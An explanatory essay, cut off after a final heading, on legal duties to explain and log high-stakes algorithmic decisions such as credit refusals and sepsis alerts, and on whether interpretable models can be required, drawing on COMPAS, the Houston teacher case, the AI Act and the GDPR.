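# Duties to Explain and Log High-Stakes AI Decisions, and Whether Interpretable Models Can Be Required

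## Black-box models, interpretable models, explanations and logs

Lenders, hospitals, employers and public agencies use software to score people, and make decisions based on the scores. Many of these decisions are high-stakes, meaning they seriously affect a person's health, liberty, income, or access to credit, work, housing or public benefits. Lawmakers have responded with duties to explain and to log. An explanation duty requires an organisation to tell the affected person, or someone acting for them, the reasons for a decision. A logging duty requires the organisation to have the system automatically record its inputs, actions and outputs. Some researchers want lawmakers to go further and adopt an interpretability mandate, which is a rule that requires models people can read, or allows unreadable ones only on stated conditions.

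The software used in these decisions is usually a statistical model. A developer gives a program many past cases with known outcomes, the program finds a formula that fits them, and the formula turns a new person's details into a number. The formula may be short enough to fit on a card or contain thousands of branching rules, and much of the dispute over explanation arises from that difference.

### A refused loan and a missed alert

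Two invented cases serve as examples from here on. In the first, a woman asks her bank for a loan. The bank buys a score from a credit bureau and turns her down because the score is below its cut-off. In the second, a hospital runs software that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a response to infection that damages the organs and often kills. One man's score never reaches the level that triggers an alert. The staff start treatment late and he dies.

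Refusals like hers are common and often come without a reason. The German consumer federation vzbv (2025) surveyed people whose applications for a loan or an instalment purchase had failed, a group it put at roughly 900,000 adults. Forty percent said they were given no reason, and another 24 percent received one but could not understand it.

The Epic Sepsis Model, from the American hospital record software supplier Epic Systems, is a close counterpart to the hospital case. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed its second version through 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The software gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it every 15 minutes. The researchers set the alert level at each site so that the model would catch 60 percent of sepsis cases and miss the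 other 40 percent. Even so, between 74 and 87 percent of the patients it flagged did not develop sepsis. A missed patient therefore need not indicate a defect. Someone has to choose the alert level, and lowering it catches more cases but gives nurses more false alarms.

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has names for the organisations involved. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority, private use aside. The credit bureau and the software company are providers; the bank and the hospital are deployers. The loan applicant and the patient are the affected persons, the people whom the decision concerns. (The Act uses that phrase too, but none of its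 68 definitions covers it.)

The same organization can be both provider and deployer, as when a bank builds its own scoring model. The roles can also be hard to separate. At all four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the second Epic model was fine-tuned on the site's own past patients before it went live, so the formula used in Ann Arbor differed slightly from the one used in Cleveland.

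### Too complex, or secret

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) distinguishes two reasons for calling a model a black box. The model may be too complicated for any human to understand, or it may be proprietary, so its owner keeps it secret. Many models are both, which makes it easy to forget that complexity and secrecy need different remedies.

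COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, is secret but probably simple. Experts designed it from surveys, and Rudin concludes from its documentation that it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. The first Epic sepsis model was similar. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* describes it as a proprietary penalised logistic regression. Such a model is essentially a weighted sum of facts about the patient, such as laboratory results and medication, so anyone with the weights could work out a score with a calculator.

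From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam ranked its welfare recipients by their predicted risk of fraud and selected about 1,000 a year for investigation. Over nearly two years, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the system's source code, the list of all 315 inputs, the finished model file and the training data, which the city disclosed by mistake. The model consisted of 500 decision trees. Each tree was a branching series of up to nine questions about a person that ended in a number, and the model combined the 500 numbers into a risk score.

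The reporters could not tell from all this how the model treated people. To find out whether being a woman raised a person's score, they had to make two copies of the data, set everyone in one to male and everyone in the other to female, run both through the model and compare the results. The model rated women as riskier, along with parents, young people and people with poor Dutch.

Publishing the formula would probably be enough to make COMPAS understandable, but disclosure was not enough for Rotterdam's model. Disclosure was still valuable, because the reporters needed the model file to run their experiment. Rudin likewise notes that people at least know which variables a complicated but open model uses, while outsiders may be unable even to query a simple model that its owner keeps secret. She adds that a company that sells scores and wants to keep its formula secret has a reason to make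 it longer, since a rival could work out a very short formula from its outputs. The second Epic model is a black box both because it is proprietary and because it is a complicated set of boosted trees, the same general type of model as Rotterdam's.

### One refusal, explained two ways

Suppose the credit bureau scores the loan applicant with a five-line points card, and the bank lends to anyone with 65 points or more.

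| Line on the card | Points if true | Her points |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment in the past two years | 30 | 30 |
| Oldest account open for at least five years | 20 | 0 |
| At most two credit applications in the past year | 20 | 0 |
| Debts below a third of yearly income | 15 | 0 |
| Same address for at least three years | 15 | 15 |
| **Total** | **100** | **45** |

She is 20 points short, and she can see what would get her the loan by adding up the points. If she stops applying for credit for a while, or waits until her oldest account turns five, she will reach 65 and get the loan. Paying down her debts alone would take her only to 60. She can check whether the bureau has counted an application she never made. She can also object to the card itself, and argue that how long someone has lived at an address is a poor reason to refuse them a loan.

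The card is an interpretable model because its makers built it under constraints that let people follow how it gets from inputs to output without a second model to explain it. Other cases are less clear. Rudin holds that no single definition of interpretability fits all fields, and describes a spectrum from models that people can understand in full to models with some light restriction, such as a score that must always rise with a particular input.

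Suppose the bureau replaces the card with 500 decision trees and feeds them the same facts along with 300 others. The output is 0.38, the bank's cut-off is 0.45, and the bank refuses her again. Nobody can take an applicant through as many as 4,500 questions in a letter, so a separate program probes the model and attaches an explanation: the main reasons were her debts and her recent credit applications. This is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the black box has given its output. It may be a feature attribution, which assigns each input a positive or negative contribution to the output, or a counterfactual explanation, which names a change that would have reversed the outcome. In Rudin's example of a counterfactual, a refused applicant would have qualified with $1,000 less debt.

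The bank could send the applicant the same letter in both cases. Anyone who doubts the letter based on the card can redo the sum, because the card is the calculation. The explanation attached to the trees is a claim about a calculation that nobody has followed, and it may be wrong. If the applicant pays off her debts because that explanation listed them first, she may be turned down again.

Researchers call an explanation faithful when it describes what the model actually computed. Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations can never be perfectly faithful, because one that matched the model everywhere would be equivalent to it, and the bank would no longer need the original trees. This argument alone does not rule out an adequate explanation for an applicant. She needs one that holds for her and for people much like her, and it could be accurate for them without covering everyone else. Testing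 is needed to show whether current methods provide even that. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still presents the distinction between interpretable models and post-hoc explanations as the one that organises the field.

Lenders use points cards. In March 2026 the German credit bureau SCHUFA announced a score from 100 to 999 that consumers can work out themselves by adding up their points on twelve criteria. According to PwC Legal, the criteria replace about 250 data points, and a person with no payment disruptions gets 264 points for that alone. SCHUFA calls the new score the world's first completely transparent score for credit checks.

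A rejected applicant in Germany still cannot assume that this score was the reason. In *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, SCHUFA reported that around 25 percent of its former industry-score customers had moved to the new score, and it expected about 50 percent to have done so by the end of 2026. Hesse (2026) reports in *Neuer Schufa-Score* that the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* found that SCHUFA runs other models alongside the published one, including a separate score for mortgages, and that some of these models are more complex.

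### Disclosure, explanation and logging

Politicians and companies tend to promise "transparency", which can mean at least four different things. An organisation can provide any one of them without the others.

| | Refused loan | Missed alert |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure that AI was used | The bank tells the applicant that a model scored her | The hospital tells patients that software is monitoring them for sepsis |
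| General explanation | The bureau publishes what counts towards the score, and how much | The software company tells the hospital what data the model uses and how many cases it misses |
| Explanation of one decision | The bank tells her which facts put her below the cut-off | The hospital tells the family why this patient's scores stayed low |
| Log | Her data as the model received them, the model version, the score, the cut-off, the time | The same for every score during his stay, and whether an alert went out |

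The AI Act deals with disclosure and general explanation in separate articles, which apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Disclosure is the least demanding duty. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, if a system of a type listed in the Act's Annex III makes or helps to make decisions about people, its deployer must tell them that they are subject to it. A single sentence could do that without telling an applicant anything more about her refusal. General explanation goes mainly to the deployer, through instructions that set out the system's purpose and proper use. A company may also explain its system to the public, as SCHUFA does with its score.

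The European Commission's *Article 86* gives a person affected by an individual decision the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right again covers only Annex III systems, with some exceptions. The deployer must provide the explanation. In the loan case, the deployer is the bank, even though the bureau built the model and may be the only party able to inspect it.

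The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 12 takes effect on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page.

A log records what a model did but does not by itself explain why. Suppose the hospital's log has an entry for 02:15 with a score of 27, an alert level of 29 and no alert. A patient who spends two days on the ward generates 192 such entries. Together they show that the software was running, which test results it had received by then, and that the man's score was two points below the alert level. They do not show why his rising heart rate moved the score so little. But nobody can reliably explain the 02:15 score months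 later without the entry, because that requires running the same inputs through the same version of the model. Traceability, the ability to reconstruct from records how a decision was made and who was responsible for each step, depends on someone storing this information at the time.

Logs can also expose faults outside the model, such as data-entry errors. Rudin points out that people enter the 130 or more factors behind a COMPAS score by hand, and that if they mistype one entry in a hundred, more than half of the questionnaires will contain at least one error. An explanation could faithfully describe how the model produced such a score even if the score counted a conviction the defendant never had. Finding that error would require checking the recorded inputs against the facts.

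Compared with all this, disclosure is nearly trivial for the loan applicant, who has a refusal letter and can start asking questions. The dead man's family received no letter, and the software gave no alert, so they may never learn that a model was scoring him unless the hospital tells them.

Each of these duties costs money, and some may expose trade secrets, so each needs a justification before the law imposes it. If the law requires reasons for individual decisions, lawmakers must also decide whether a post-hoc explanation of 500 trees is enough, or whether the model itself must be readable, like the points card. If the applicant or the family goes to court, it also matters what a log, an explanation or a readable model would help them prove.

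## Arguments for and against a duty to give reasons

Anyone who wants the law to require reasons has to say what people would do with them. The information a loan applicant needs to qualify next year differs from what a teacher needs to check whether a computer got her rating wrong, or what a reporter needs to find out whether a city's fraud model treats women more harshly than men. Most arguments for the duty, and most objections to it, are convincing for one of these purposes and weaker for the others.

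### Correcting mistakes and planning ahead

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), starts from an interest she calls informed self-advocacy. This means people being able to present their interests and values to decision-makers, adjust their conduct to the decision-makers' rules, and hold them accountable for mistakes. She treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do, justified when it is necessary to protect an important interest and does not impose too great a burden.

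1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy when they live under powerful institutions that they cannot avoid.
2. Opaque rules and opaque models threaten that interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives do.
4. Explanations come at a tolerable cost.
5. So people have a right to explanations from these institutions.

Private bodies count as unavoidable if they provide goods that people can hardly do without, so a bank, like a welfare office, can owe explanations.

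Premise 3 needs the most defence, because evidence of wrongdoing might serve the same purpose with less burden. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skill service jobs and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint even though nobody had explained the rejections to Behm. Vredenburgh answers that most applicants have no lawyer in the family and would not find a "red" suspicious. They would need the employer's reasons for thinking the test relevant to the job.

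That is true, but an auditor who tested the hiring software for discrimination could also help those applicants, without explaining any of the rejections. Vredenburgh accepts that for some decisions, such as hiring, the duty to explain can wait until there is statistical evidence of unfairness. Her premise is much stronger for planning, because a loan applicant could learn from an audit that the bank's model is fair and still not know how to get a loan.

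To help people plan, Vredenburgh wants institutions to describe their rules in general terms and say what tends to bring about the result the rules reward, such as repaying a loan. The second part can mislead without the first. Living at one address for three years earns 15 points on the bureau's card but probably does little to make anyone repay, so an applicant told only what makes people repay would not learn about those points. For a complicated model, Vredenburgh suggests describing a simpler set of rules in place of the real one, and she thinks such explanations are possible and inexpensive. Premise 4 therefore depends on whether the simpler rules accurately describe how the model treats people like this applicant.

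Vredenburgh concludes that the right to explanation rules out an opaque system when the stakes are high, the decision imposes a harm or concerns an entitlement, and people have no chance to learn how to comply. Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg are more sceptical in *No right to an explanation*. According to MINT Research's *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* (2025), they consider a general right often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

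### Two courts on secret scores

The US Constitution forbids states from taking away a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law, which includes a fair chance to answer the case against them. One argument for a duty to give reasons applies this requirement to scores.

1. The state may not take someone's liberty or job on the basis of information that the person has no fair chance to challenge.
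2. People have no fair chance to challenge a score if they cannot check how the program produced it.
3. So the state may not take someone's liberty or job on the basis of a score that they cannot check.

Eric Loomis made this argument in Wisconsin and lost. Prosecutors said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, the reoffending score described earlier, put him at high risk on all three scales. The judge cited the score as one reason for ruling out probation and sentenced Loomis to six years of confinement followed by five of supervision.

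In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a judge may consider a COMPAS score without violating due process. Loomis had seen the same report as the judge. It listed 21 questions and answers, including that police had arrested him 12 times, so he could check those facts and argue that other information showed the score was wrong. Under the court's conditions, judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or let it settle whether the person can safely live under supervision. They must give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the score. The report must also carry written warnings, including one that the developer keeps the weighting secret.

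Checking the number of arrests would not have shown Loomis whether the program had weighed them sensibly. The warning is little help to judges either, because they learn that the score may be wrong but not whether it is likely to be too high or too low. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS a significant problem. The justices had refused the developer's request to file a brief, then asked both sides how the program worked and got few answers. The trial judge made the case easier by saying that he would have passed the same sentence without the score. In effect, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a score that nobody in the courtroom could check, provided that it had limited influence on the sentence.

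From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers with software from the company SAS, which compared the growth in their students' test results with the state average. The district could refuse to renew a teacher's contract because of low ratings, and it aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. SAS did not show its code to the teachers or the district. The teachers' expert had far more access than any teacher would get and still could not reproduce the scores. Even after finding a mistake in a score, the district would not promptly correct it, because that meant paying SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change every other teacher's score.

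In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. The appeal court in that case found the process unfair because the urine samples had been destroyed, so the controllers could no longer arrange their own tests. The Houston judge reasoned that teachers must likewise be able to test their scores. SAS could keep its trade secrets, but if it did, the remedy was to overturn the district's policy.

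The judge refused to dismiss the teachers' claim about procedure before trial and ruled for the district on everything else. The decision did not hold the scoring system unconstitutional, although people sometimes describe it that way. The district settled before trial in October 2017, paying $237,000 in legal fees and agreeing to stop using the system, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017). The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement ended firings based on such scores in practice, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

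The courts differed mainly because the scores carried different weight. On premise 2, the Houston case also shows that someone can check a score without understanding it. An explanation of the chemistry would not have helped the air traffic controllers, who needed the urine samples themselves. A teacher's expert with the right data and a working copy of the program could confirm a score to the second decimal place without knowing why it was low. That precision matters because a score of −1.99 earns a better rating than −2.01. Due process therefore supports access to records and a way to rerun the model at least as firmly as it supports an explanation. It does not help the loan applicant, because the constitutional rule binds the state and her bank is a private company.

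### A refusal can be well explained and unjust

The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas considered separately whether the software had applied its rules correctly to the right data and whether the teachers' scores measured good teaching. The teachers lost on the second question because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools which may produce only marginal results". A teacher with full access to the code could have confirmed that SAS had calculated her score correctly and still have lost her job because the score was a poor measure of her teaching.

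Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas argue in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018) that describing how a model reaches its results does not show that its rules are good, and that people also need to know how and why the developers chose those rules in order to judge them.

Suppose the credit bureau adds a sixth line to its points card, deducting 25 points from anyone whose parents were born abroad. An applicant with 70 points on the other five lines, enough for a loan, drops to 45, and the bank refuses her. It sends her the card, which is a complete and faithful explanation, and she can redo the sum herself. The refusal is still plainly unjust, even if the bureau's data showed that children of immigrants missed slightly more payments. The explanation helps her by showing which rule she should challenge, but it does not justify that rule, and the bank would fully comply with a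 law that required only an explanation.

The opposite mistake is to give a justification without an explanation. Loomis objected that COMPAS took his sex into account, and the Wisconsin court answered that this made the scores more accurate. But the two sides disagreed about how the program used sex, and nobody could settle the question because the developer kept the program's workings secret. The court's justification is hard to trust because nobody could compare it with what the program did.

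Vredenburgh asks for both causal explanations, which help people plan, and normative ones, which give the reasons for a rule and for applying it to the case. If lawmakers want banks to defend their rules, they will have to ask for that explicitly.

### Answering to the public

Another argument for the duty concerns citizens in general more than the person who lost out. The philosopher Seth Lazar, according to MINT Research's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*, holds that governing power must be open to wide public knowledge and to challenge, and that opaque computer systems may make this impossible. In steps:

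1. Those who govern must use their power in ways that the public can know about and challenge.
2. The public cannot do this if officials rely on systems that they cannot explain.
3. So officials must be able to explain the systems they use.

Premise 1 is hard to deny for a welfare office. Premise 2 is less certain, and even if true, it does not imply that each person is owed a letter. Once the reporters in Rotterdam had the model file, they could test how the city's model treated women without understanding how it worked.

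A general explanation did help people who were sent automated welfare debts in Australia. The government's program assumed that people earned their yearly income evenly through the year, so those with seasonal work seemed to have earned too much in the weeks when they had no work and claimed benefits. Once campaigners publicised the method, Vredenburgh reports, people could correct mistaken debts without learning why the program had sent their particular notice. Publishing the rule and letting outsiders test the system seem to provide most of what public accountability requires.

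### Whether people meet the same standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues worry in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018) that critics hold software to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. Hill reconstructs this argument in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* in three steps, paraphrased here.

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
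2. If so, it is a mistake to want them to be more transparent.
3. So it is a mistake to want them to be more transparent.

There is good evidence that people explain their decisions badly. *Toward a Fairer Parole Process* (Heller, Green and colleagues, 2021) studied parole denials in New York and found that the board relied at least partly on ill-defined concerns about public safety in 40 percent of sampled interviews. The board may cite a secret score to a prisoner and then give vague reasons of its own.

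Premise 1 is still doubtful. Giving reasons tends to constrain a person's later decisions. A loan officer who tells one customer that she has too much debt will find it awkward to lend to the next customer with the same debts. But a program that attaches reasons to the output of a model made of 500 decision trees doesn't change how the model decides later cases.

Hill attacks premise 2, which is weaker still. If judges and loan officers are opaque, that may be a reason to demand more of them, as some laws already do. In the United Kingdom, employers must give particular reasons for a dismissal if the employee asks. There are also grounds for asking more of software than of people. A bank can run the same application through its model twice with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a loan officer. A fault in a credit bureau's model can also harm an applicant at every bank that buys the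 score, whereas a biased loan officer harms only her own customers. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022), also defend a double standard and specify two kinds of situation in which algorithms should meet the higher one.

Zerilli and colleagues are right that it would be odd to reject an account of a model just because it leaves out some of the arithmetic, since nobody expects a judge to describe her neurons. It is fairer to ask for the facts that counted and the rule that connected them to the result.

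### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Another argument against requiring explanations comes from medicine. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. He also gives the example of lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder. Evidence that the drugs helped was enough for doctors to prescribe them.

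1. Doctors may use a treatment that nobody understands if good trials show that it works.
2. A model of proven accuracy is in the same position as such a treatment.
3. So hospitals may use the model without an explanation of how it works.

Premise 2 is flawed because drug trials measure whether patients get better, while studies of prediction models often measure only whether the predictions were right. A correct alert doesn't help a patient if nurses ignore it. The second Epic sepsis model also differs from site to site, unlike a drug, so a good result in Cleveland is weak evidence about the version in Ann Arbor.

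These are arguments for more testing. A hospital that regularly tested its sepsis software on its own patients, and checked whether the alerts led to earlier treatment, could fairly compare it to a drug, as London does. When a well-tested drug fails one patient, doctors often cannot say why, and few people conclude that they should not have prescribed it. Somebody should still check the records and ask the people involved, so that the dead man's family can learn whether the software was running, whether it had received his blood results, and who chose the alert level.

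The comparison with drugs fits the refused loan much less well. Patients usually take a drug for their own benefit and can decline it. The bank scores a loan applicant for its own benefit, and a refusal leaves her worse off. Proof that the score predicts missed payments well across 100,000 customers is enough for the bank, but the applicant wants to know whether the bureau made a mistake about her.

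Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, would judge automated decisions mainly by their outcomes. She argues that satisfying people's reasons for wanting explanations requires something that is difficult, perhaps impossible, to extract from automated systems. Outcome tests could show that, among applicants who would have repaid, a lender rejects women more often than men, but they would not correct one woman's file if it wrongly recorded a missed payment.

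### The burden on the person harmed

In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubt that individual explanations will do much good even when the law provides them.

1. An individual right to an explanation works only if the person harmed asks for one, understands it and complains.
2. Most people lack the time, money or expertise to do so.
3. Those who do complain can at best fix their own case, and the fault in the system remains.
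4. So a law that relies on individual explanations will leave most faulty systems running.

Premise 2 is plausible. Many of the refused borrowers in the vzbv survey could not understand the reasons they received. When Indiana automated its welfare offices, applicants received "failure to cooperate" notices. Before the change, a caseworker could have told them which signature was missing. A state senator complained that applicants no longer had anyone to call.

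Premise 3 assumes that people act alone. Vredenburgh accepts that people need help and proposes free access to experts, who would explain decisions, take up complaints and notice patterns across many cases. A rejected job applicant cannot show discrimination from a single letter, but an adviser with several hundred cases might have enough evidence to ask for the employer's overall figures. US regulators treat it as a warning sign if a hiring procedure selects one group at less than 80 percent of the rate for the group selected most often.

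Such advisers cost money and see only the people who come to them. A patient whom the sepsis software missed is unlikely to do so. Edwards and Veale's objection therefore rules out making explanations the main safeguard, but it does not justify refusing one to a loan applicant who asks.

### Gaming and trade secrets

De Laat (2018), in *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data*, considers several objections to full transparency. One is that publishing the data invades privacy. Another is that publishing a sophisticated algorithm may achieve little because nobody can understand it. Companies most often object that transparency would let people game the algorithm and would weaken the company's competitive position.

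1. If people know how a model works, some will raise their scores without becoming better risks, and rivals will copy it.
2. This makes models less accurate and less worth developing.
3. So deciders should not have to disclose how their models work.

How much gaming to expect depends on the input. An applicant who pays off her debts to gain 15 points has probably become a better risk, while one who stays registered at an old address for the same gain has only misled the bank. The credit bureau could drop the address from the score and lose little. Fraud detection is a harder case, because a tax office that published how it picks returns for audit would be telling cheats what to avoid. Even then, it can keep the selection rule secret and still tell a person it accuses what the accusation is based on.

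The claim that disclosure helps competitors has less support than companies suggest. Rebecca Wexler, then a lawyer at the Legal Aid Society in New York, compared rival suppliers of criminal justice software in *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017). The developer of TrueAllele, a DNA-matching program, told courts that showing defendants his code would let competitors copy it. But STRmix, a competitor that claimed 54 percent of the US market, had a policy of showing defendants its code under a protective order, which forbids them to share it. Its developer said the business depended on training and support. Secrecy can also hide faults. New York City fought for years to withhold the code of its own DNA program. When a federal judge ordered the city to show it to one defendant, experts who examined it soon found an undisclosed function that was likely to help prosecutors.

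*Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* extends Wexler's study of trade secrets to criminal justice as a whole. Protective orders let lawyers and experts examine code in private, which suits a trial but not a letter to a loan applicant. The applicant rarely needs the code, though, because four lines of the points card would tell her most of what she wants to know. EU law lets courts and authorities weigh requests for such information against a company's trade secrets case by case.

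### What Glenn Rodríguez needed

Police arrested Glenn Rodríguez at 16 for his part in an armed robbery that left a car dealership employee dead. Twenty-six years later, after a decade without a disciplinary infraction, he asked a New York parole board to release him. In July 2016 the board refused, citing his high COMPAS risk score for prison misconduct.

Rodríguez could see the answers on his form. The evaluator had ticked yes to question 19, which was whether he appeared to have "notable disciplinary issues". That looked like an error, but without the weights he could not tell whether it affected his score. He asked other prisoners to show him their results and worked out a counterfactual explanation by comparing them. One man's answers matched his except for question 19. Another prisoner got a reassessment in which that answer changed from yes to no, and his score fell from 8 to 1 on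 the ten-point scale.

Wexler's two published accounts differ on what happened next. In The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017), Rodríguez could not explain the effect of the error or persuade anyone to correct it, because he did not know the weights. In the fuller Washington Monthly version, he did both. A prison official wrote to him in September that the answer should be changed before his next hearing, but nobody changed it. He went back to the board in January 2017 with the same score, and the board released him anyway.

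According to the fuller account, his input data revealed the error, and he had an explanation that convinced the official responsible, but it didn't help him because nobody had to act on it. He lacked a right to have the answer reviewed and the score recalculated before the board saw it again. The shorter account, taken alone, would suggest that he lacked an explanation.

With that right, Rodríguez might not have needed the explanation. An official could have entered "no" for Question 19, rerun the program and read the new score without revealing any weights. (This would have been much harder in Houston, where changing one score could change all the others.) But Question 19 asks for an opinion, and an evaluator who insisted on "yes" could have denied that there was any error to correct. Rodríguez would then have needed the evaluator's reasons and someone to hear him argue against them. As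 Vredenburgh observes, an explanation cannot overturn a decision without an appeals process, but people who cannot tell whether they should appeal will get little use from that process.

### When to require reasons, records or outcome tests

| Purpose | What it mainly calls for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Planning what to change | Reasons for the decision | The facts that put the applicant below the cut-off |
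| Challenging a rule | Reasons for the rule | Why the bureau counts years at one address |
| Finding a wrong input | Records | Rodríguez's answer to question 19 |
| Checking the calculation | Records, and a way to rerun the model | The Houston teachers' scores |
| Finding bias or frequent errors | Outcome testing | Sepsis alerts compared with later diagnoses |

The bank that refused the loan should give the applicant both its reasons and the inputs it recorded. Reasons alone may accurately describe how the bank decided without revealing that it used somebody else's missed payment. If she saw only the inputs, she would have to guess which of them to change. She also needs someone at the bank with the authority to correct the file and score her again. Outcome tests offer a different protection by checking whether the model rejects people like her too often, and a regulator or researcher can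 run them without waiting for her to complain.

Testing should be the hospital's first priority, because it can reveal a badly chosen alert level before another patient dies. Keeping records should come second, because the family and any investigator will need them to find out what happened that night. Sending patients the reasons for every low score would do very little good, because nobody would know which scores mattered until a patient fell ill.

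## What current law requires deciders to explain

A loan applicant's right to reasons for a decision depends on where she lives, and sometimes on whether anyone at the bank looked at her file. In the European Union, she can rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and possibly the AI Act. In the United States, the federal Regulation B entitles her to specific reasons if she is refused credit. Colorado and California also have rules on automated decisions in several fields that take effect on 1 January 2027.

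| Law | Who must explain | When | What is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Whoever made the automated decision, which can be the credit bureau | Normally within a month of her request | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in plain language |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer | On request, with no deadline in the article | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |
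| Regulation B | The lender | Within 30 days of a completed application, or later if she has to ask for the reasons | The specific principal reasons |
| Colorado | The deployer | Within 30 days of the decision | The decision and the system's role; draft rules add the principal reasons |
| California | Businesses above a certain size | Before use, and again on request | How the system processed her data, what it produced and how the business used that |

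### The dispute over the GDPR

The GDPR requires organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions. This duty applies when an organisation collects data from a person (Article 13), when it gets the data elsewhere (Article 14) and when the person asks (Article 15). Article 22 gives people a right not to face such decisions if the effects are legal or similarly significant, except where the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

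The word "explanation" appears in recital 71 but not in these articles. Recitals are introductory statements that guide courts in reading a regulation but create no rights by themselves. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in 2016 that the GDPR would nonetheless create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi answered in 2017 that it would not. They pointed out that lawmakers had considered putting the right in the binding text but left it in the recital. They also argued that Article 13 requires notice before there is any decision to explain, so "the logic involved" must mean a general description of the system, and that Article 15 uses the same words.

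Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in the same year that information is "meaningful" only if it helps the person use her other rights. To use her right to contest a decision, for example, she needs to know what to contest. The argument was still unresolved when the GDPR began to apply in May 2018.

### The ten-euro phone contract

A mobile phone company in Austria refused to give a woman, known in the case as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as unable to pay. When she sought an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic facts about her. It also gave her a score that indicated very good credit.

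An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough. The company added nothing, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had complied. CK went back to court. A court-appointed expert wanted the company to hand over her data, the formula, the value it had given her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. To let her check this information, the expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year.

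In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. Much like Selbst and Powles, the court reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it, so it read Article 15 together with the right to contest and recital 71.

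Under the judgment, a company cannot satisfy the duty by sending a complex formula or by describing every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The expert's list would not have been enough on its own. Complexity does not excuse a company from explaining either, so a bureau with 500 decision trees owes applicants an explanation just as one with a points card does.

The explanation must also describe the procedure and principles "actually applied". Dun & Bradstreet had described equal weighting and good credit, which did not fit the refusal, so the judges required it to explain how the real profile had come about. This comes close to requiring faithful explanations, although the judgment does not settle how closely a simplified explanation must match the model.

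The judges suggested that a national court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result. This kind of counterfactual explanation suits an applicant who wants to know how to qualify, but it can be true and still leave out the most important fact. The unjust points card described earlier deducts 25 points from anyone whose parents were born abroad. An applicant with 45 points could reach the cut-off of 65 if she both reduced her debts and stayed longer at her address, because those lines are worth 15 points each. The bureau could truthfully tell her so without mentioning her parents. But the judgment also requires that she be able to understand which of her data the company used, and an honest answer would reveal the deduction.

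CK wanted enough information to verify the explanation herself, but the judges answered only part of this. She can check whether the company has the right facts about her, because the GDPR separately entitles her to a copy of her data. The judges did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum that every company must provide.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. Under the judgment, a company that wants to withhold information on this ground must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the judges ruled that such a law is incompatible with the GDPR. The process can be very slow. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the European one, which then sent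 her case back to Vienna.

### When a score counts as a decision

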